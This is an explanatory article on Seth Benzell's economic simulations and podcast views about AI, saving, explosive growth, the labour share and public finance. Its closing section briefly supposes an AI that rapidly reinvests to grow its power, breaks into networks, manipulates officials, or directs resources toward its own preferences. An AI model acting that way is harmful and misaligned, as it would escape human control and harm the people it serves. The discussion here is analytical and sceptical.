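Benzell and Ye also tested a policy that encourages young American workers to save more, broadly in line with the saving argument. It helps low-skilled people born between 1980 and 2009, but lowers US output by 5% by 2100. Most of the extra saving flows into a world market where it makes little difference, and the taxes that pay for the policy discourage work.

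Pensions also become harder to fund through payroll taxes. In the 2026 simulations, the US payroll tax rate in 2100 rises from 28.2% to 37.5% because wages make up a smaller share of the economy. Total taxes on personal income fall from 47.0% to 25.9%, so the country could afford its pensions if it stopped relying on wages to fund them.

### What the equations leave out

In the scenario called transformative, world output grows by about 2.5% a year between 2017 and 2100, only slightly faster than the 2.3% in the baseline.

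One reason is that AI in the model does not speed up research. Benzell and colleagues fix each region's path of general productivity in advance, and adopting the frontier technology does not change it. The frontier also follows a fixed schedule and stops advancing in 2050. Benzell and Ye tried a variant with an extra 0.7% of productivity growth a year, but they assumed this figure rather than deriving it from AI doing research.

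The model also leaves out new tasks, since it has one good and no separate jobs to automate or invent. If people kept finding new work, as Acemoglu and Restrepo expect, labour would regain some of its share of income, but in all these scenarios the frontier moves steadily away from labour as a whole.

Machines also cannot fully replace people in the model. The production formula multiplies the inputs together, so output would be zero if any of the three groups stopped working. Even with capital's share at 60%, multiplying capital by 1,000 would multiply output by only about 63 if the number of workers stayed the same. The robots in Benzell's earlier work with Sachs did not have this limit.

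Benzell and Ye planned to simulate capital shares of 90% or more, but some countries that did not automate, such as Mexico, lost so much capital that they could no longer afford their planned welfare payments. The reassuring result about saving therefore comes from economies in which workers still receive at least about two fifths of income.

*Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* reviews models that go further and concludes that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically and lower the labour share. Automating research as well would bring the change sooner. Wages could rise or fall, because output would grow rapidly while workers' share of it rapidly shrank.

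## What does Benzell say about AI, growth, work and welfare?

The economies in Benzell's global simulations always need some human workers, but in his public comments he often considers an economy that needs none. In his Stanford Digital Economy Lab profile, he writes that if AI agents and robots can do anything, the level of capital investment will determine output, so "the most important growth policy is national savings policy".

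In today's economy, saving more raises growth only for a while. Machines need people to work with them, so each extra machine adds less output than the last. If capital earns a third of income, raising the national saving rate from 30% to 40% eventually lifts output by about 15%, after which growth returns to its old pace.

If robots can do all the work, the thousandth robot adds as much as the first. Output is then A × K, where K is the stock of robots and computers and A is what each unit of it produces in a year. The growth rate becomes

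growth rate = national saving rate × A − d

where d is the share of the stock that wears out each year. Suppose A is 0.3 and d is 5%. An economy that saves 30% of its income grows by 4% a year, and one that saves 40% grows by 7% a year, for as long as it keeps saving.

The word "national" is harder to defend. In Benzell and Ye's 2024 simulations, most of the extra saving by young Americans flowed abroad, and US output fell. People still did much of the work in that model, so the result doesn't refute his claim about full automation. But savings could flow abroad under full automation too, and a country that saved more would then own more of the world's robots without necessarily having more of them at home.

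Most of Benzell's other public views come from *Justified Posteriors*, the podcast he hosts with Fradkin. As Fradkin explained in Marginal Revolution's *New AI and economics podcast* (2025), the hosts state their beliefs, read and discuss a paper, then say how much it has changed those beliefs. The probabilities they give are spoken guesses and do not come from Benzell's models. The hosts have also interviewed guests, including Daron Acemoglu on "pro-worker AI" in September 2026 and the economist Philip Trammell on a global AI treaty in October.

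### Could the world economy soon grow by 20% a year?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built a model called GATE that links spending on chips and AI research to automation, and automation to economic growth. In its default scenario, world output grows by 23% in 2027. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (Benzell and Fradkin, 2025), a May 2025 discussion of the model, Benzell put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at one in a thousand. He gave the same figure after reading the paper, but said that thinking the scenario through had made him slightly more sceptical.

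Benzell tried to construct a case in which world growth could reach 20%, supposing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can, arrived tomorrow. Nobody could build enough robots by 2027 to take over physical work, so AI could at most do the quarter or so of work that people can do remotely, and it would have to take over practically all of it at once. Output would also have to rise by an average of 20% across everything people produce, including the ore that miners dig by hand.

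Benzell's doubt is mainly about economics. He accepted that there might be something like an intelligence explosion within a few years, and put the chance of reaching AGI without another major breakthrough at about 50%. But he thought such an AI would take longer to transform the economy.

Epoch AI argues that explosive growth is a robust result, because companies can add AI workers much faster than a population can add human ones. Benzell's savings argument relies on the same mechanism, but he and Epoch disagree about when it starts to matter. Benzell expects the largest gains late in the process, because automation first has to raise incomes, some of which people then save and invest in more automation. He also complained that Epoch's GATE model hardly allows for anything but explosive growth. With the most pessimistic settings its website would accept, he still got growth of 10% in 2030.

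Benzell's main criticism was of how GATE models saving. It assumes that a single household makes all the world's saving decisions. A year earlier, Benzell had told a member of Epoch's team to let users set the saving rate themselves. He argued that if workers' two-thirds share of income moves to the owners of capital, it matters whether those owners are more or less patient than the workers were. Fradkin replied that economists have learned a good deal from single-household models, including those of the growth economist Charles Jones. Benzell answered that governments also change national saving when they decide how much to borrow, which Fradkin accepted as a fair point.

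Benzell started out 90% confident that a model like GATE would help people plan for different futures. He ended by calling it a useful intellectual contribution but "not quite a practical tool yet", without giving a new percentage.

He also takes interest rates as evidence against an imminent takeoff, using a test derived by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish. Rates should rise if people expect AI to make them much richer soon, or to destroy the world, because either belief discourages saving, but rates have not soared. In February 2026, Benzell and Fradkin reported on *Justified Posteriors* that this argument had convinced Benzell but not Fradkin. The economics blogger Noah Smith, a later guest, joked that all propositions about real interest rates are wrong. He answered more seriously that markets do expect considerable growth from AI, but nothing as extreme as 20% a year.

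Smith's answer is compatible with Benzell's argument, which rules out only an extreme takeoff that investors can foresee. Investors could also be wrong, and saving by ageing populations could hide a modest effect of AI on interest rates.

### Would people still earn a living after AGI?

Pascual Restrepo, who sat on Benzell's dissertation committee, addresses this question in *We Won't Be Missed*. In his model, the supply of computers and robots grows without limit, and they can eventually do any valuable work. Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from "accessory" work, which it can grow without. Machines take over all the bottleneck work, but people keep some accessory work because machines are more valuable elsewhere. The labour share falls towards zero, but wages don't fall below their level before AGI, because people could always break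 away and run their old economy among themselves.

Benzell and Fradkin (2025) discussed the paper that October in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* Benzell gave the following estimates for the world a century after AGI.

| Outcome | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share falls from about 60% to somewhere around 5–20% | over 90% | unchanged |
| Labour share falls below 1% | under 10% | unchanged |
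| Average real wage is higher than today | 70% | 69% |

The written notes for the episode give the last figure as 71%, but in the conversation he settled on 69%. Fradkin started at 80%.

The forecasts for wages and for the labour share are compatible. If the labour share fell from 60% to 10%, output per worker would have to grow sixfold to keep wages level. That would take a century of growth at 1.8% a year, which is roughly an ordinary rate. It is therefore fairly gloomy to forecast a 31% chance that wages will be lower than today after a hundred years with machines that can do almost anything.

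Benzell doubts that the labour share will reach zero, because he thinks people will insist on having humans do certain things. His example is the *pidyon haben*, a Jewish ceremony in which parents redeem a firstborn son by paying five silver coins to a *kohen*, a member of the priestly family. When Fradkin suggested that a virtual kohen could collect the money, Benzell replied that a human rabbi would decide whether that counted.

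Benzell is less convinced by Restrepo's floor under wages. To explain the logic, he imagines a whaler whose friend invents the oil well. If oil were the only good, the whaler would still have as much oil as before. But if people want oil only in combination with other things, the new oil lowers its price and ruins him. Restrepo's floor works like the first case, since people can ignore the machines and carry on as before.

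Benzell objects that machines might use up the resources people need to carry on. If people went back to the forest to make their own tools, a powerful AI might already have taken the wood. Investors might also stop paying for the equipment and training that make people productive, because AI would earn them more. This is a more extreme form of the crowding out in "Robots Are Us". Benzell thinks wages will hold up only if some essential kind of work still requires people.

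Fradkin agreed that the breakaway argument was weak, but he questioned whether wages were the right thing to worry about. He argued that if AI does what people want and people own it, they could live very well on income from capital even if their labour were worthless. Benzell replied that if labour's share of income is 0%, capital's share is 100%. He thereby conceded that low wages need not mean poverty, but welfare would then depend mainly on who owns the capital. In his own papers, later generations are worse off because they inherit none.

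Benzell is more open than Kotlikoff to Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument that technology will keep creating work for people. In the GATE episode, he said that one of the model's faults was that it left out new tasks. He could imagine new tasks appearing faster than AI can learn them, though he did not think this was the most likely outcome.

A study of present-day AI changed Benzell's mind far more than any of this theory did. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel ran an experiment in which some applicants for call-centre jobs in the Philippines had a voice interview with an AI, some had one with a human recruiter, and others could choose. Applicants interviewed by AI were more likely to get an offer, and more of them stayed in the job. In January 2026, Benzell raised his confidence that AI interviews work for call-centre jobs from 40% to 90%, and Fradkin raised his from 20% to 75%.

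The result made Benzell only modestly more confident about AI interviews for other jobs. It added one percentage point to his estimate of the chance that AI will significantly improve the matching of workers to jobs in the next five to ten years. The benefit may have come partly from faster scheduling, since the AI was available immediately while applicants had to wait for a human interviewer.

### Does Benzell still believe that automation could make people poorer?

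In a 2026 conversation with Alex Imas, a behavioural economist at the University of Chicago, Benzell said that Isaac Asimov's novel *The Caves of Steel* had inspired "Robots Are Us". In the novel, people live in a huge underground city, mostly on welfare, and riot when a robot threatens to take a job in a shoe shop. They have advanced robots but very few. In Benzell's reading, they are poor because they are too impatient to save and build more robots.

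Imas had written about this model alongside one of his own, in which the danger is too little spending. AI moves income from workers to rich owners, who eventually have everything they want and stop buying. Firms then cut production. The economy shrinks only if interest rates are also stuck at zero and neither the central bank nor the government can do enough to help. Imas considers this unlikely.

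In the disaster Imas models, interest rates are stuck at their minimum, while in Benzell's they rise sharply because nobody wants to save. Benzell would bet on high interest rates, since he expects people who foresee a richer future to spend more now.

Imas objected that the harm in "Robots Are Us" occurs only under "Goldilocks" conditions, and that a slightly different saving rate gives a very different result. Benzell largely agreed. For the harm to occur, the robots have to be productive enough to draw investment away from everything that helps workers, but not so productive that the extra output makes up for lower saving.

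Fradkin added that many wealthy old people don't spend their money, and that a society in this trap might develop a new religious or rationalist movement in favour of saving. Benzell replied that most families do spend their fortunes, though over several generations. But he conceded that his result is "unstable", because if one large enough group stayed patient, such as the Catholic Church or Harvard's endowment, it would earn very high returns and eventually rebuild the capital stock.

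That rescue could take a long time. If a patient group owned 1% of the capital and its wealth grew by 5% a year, it would need about 80 years for its holdings to equal half of today's stock. It also might not help workers, because extra saving does not raise wages in his simplest robot model. Workers would gain in "Robots Are Us", where more physical capital raises the value of their code, but the patient group would still own the capital.

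Benzell now sees immiserating growth as a real possibility, but only under special conditions. This fits his 2021 finding that the saving effect is small when automation continues at its historical pace. He is less pessimistic than Kotlikoff, who doubts that new tasks will rescue workers. But Benzell expects workers to lose most of their share of income.

Imas drew the broader lesson that many people could be worse off even while GDP grows. Benzell joked that this made everything he had said about GDP irrelevant. In May 2025 he had also suggested that economists looking back a century from now might find large gains in quality of life that today's GDP figures miss, and this was one reason he did not put the chance of explosive growth at zero. He and Fradkin returned to the problem in August 2026, when they read Trammell and Jones on measuring living standards. Trammell had said more bluntly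 in an interview with Epoch AI that real GDP "is not a quantity".

### What should governments do?

Benzell worries about public debt because of the importance he places on saving. When a government runs a large deficit, it absorbs savings that could have paid for machines. In the GATE episode, he described deficits as a "huge government lever" on the saving rate.

He also thinks a rapid AI takeoff could put government finances at risk. Faster growth would bring in more tax, but governments might have to support people who lose their jobs and pay for an arms race. Interest rates could also soar. Governments regularly replace old loans with new ones, so they would soon be paying the higher rates on much of their debt.

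In Benzell's simulations, the return on capital in 2100 is 4.5 percentage points higher in the transformative AI scenario than in the baseline. If government borrowing costs rose as much, a country whose debt equalled its GDP would eventually pay an extra 4.5% of GDP a year in interest, about as much as his proposed basic income would cost.

Imas suggested a fund that would own assets on behalf of the public and pay every household an equal amount, with stakes that people could not sell. Benzell replied that the timing of the payments matters. If the fund paid out only in retirement, he said, people would spend less of their income, and the fund might not solve the problem. That is clearly true if the problem is too little spending. In his own model, timing also matters because people who expect money in retirement have less reason to save when young. Paying them while they are young would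 give them more to save, as the grant does in his earlier work with Sachs.

He has asked for economic models that include government decisions about AI itself, such as safety checks that slow its development and licensing rules that keep it out of some jobs. He did not say which he would choose.

### How worried is he about AI itself?

Benzell says much less about AI safety in these conversations than about saving. In October 2025, he told Fradkin that he was not "super worried" about AI catastrophe. He associates power with GDP, which rises steadily in the growth models he trusts, so an overnight explosion in an AI's power would be unlike anything in those models.

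Fradkin replied that steady exponential growth can still be extremely fast. He said nobody knows how much of its output an AI would reinvest, and that it might build an automated factory and triple in size within a week. Benzell answered that steady exponential growth is different from growth that reaches infinity in a finite time, as it does in some models, but this did not reassure Fradkin.

Fradkin has the stronger argument here. Benzell himself argued against GATE that AI could become enormously capable well before it had much effect on GDP. If so, slow GDP growth is weak evidence of how dangerous an AI might be. A system that could break into computer networks or manipulate officials could be dangerous without owning a large part of the economy.

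Benzell and Fradkin devoted an episode to the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Benzell noted that the document is emphatically opposed to what Nietzsche called the will to power, roughly a drive to grow stronger and dominate. Anthropic wants Claude to have this character, but training may not reliably produce it.

Fradkin has also asked what would happen if AI systems had preferences of their own. They might value space exploration far more than people do and direct the world's resources towards it. Benzell called this a very good question, but said he had read Restrepo's paper as if only human welfare counted. Benzell's own welfare estimates also cover only people.
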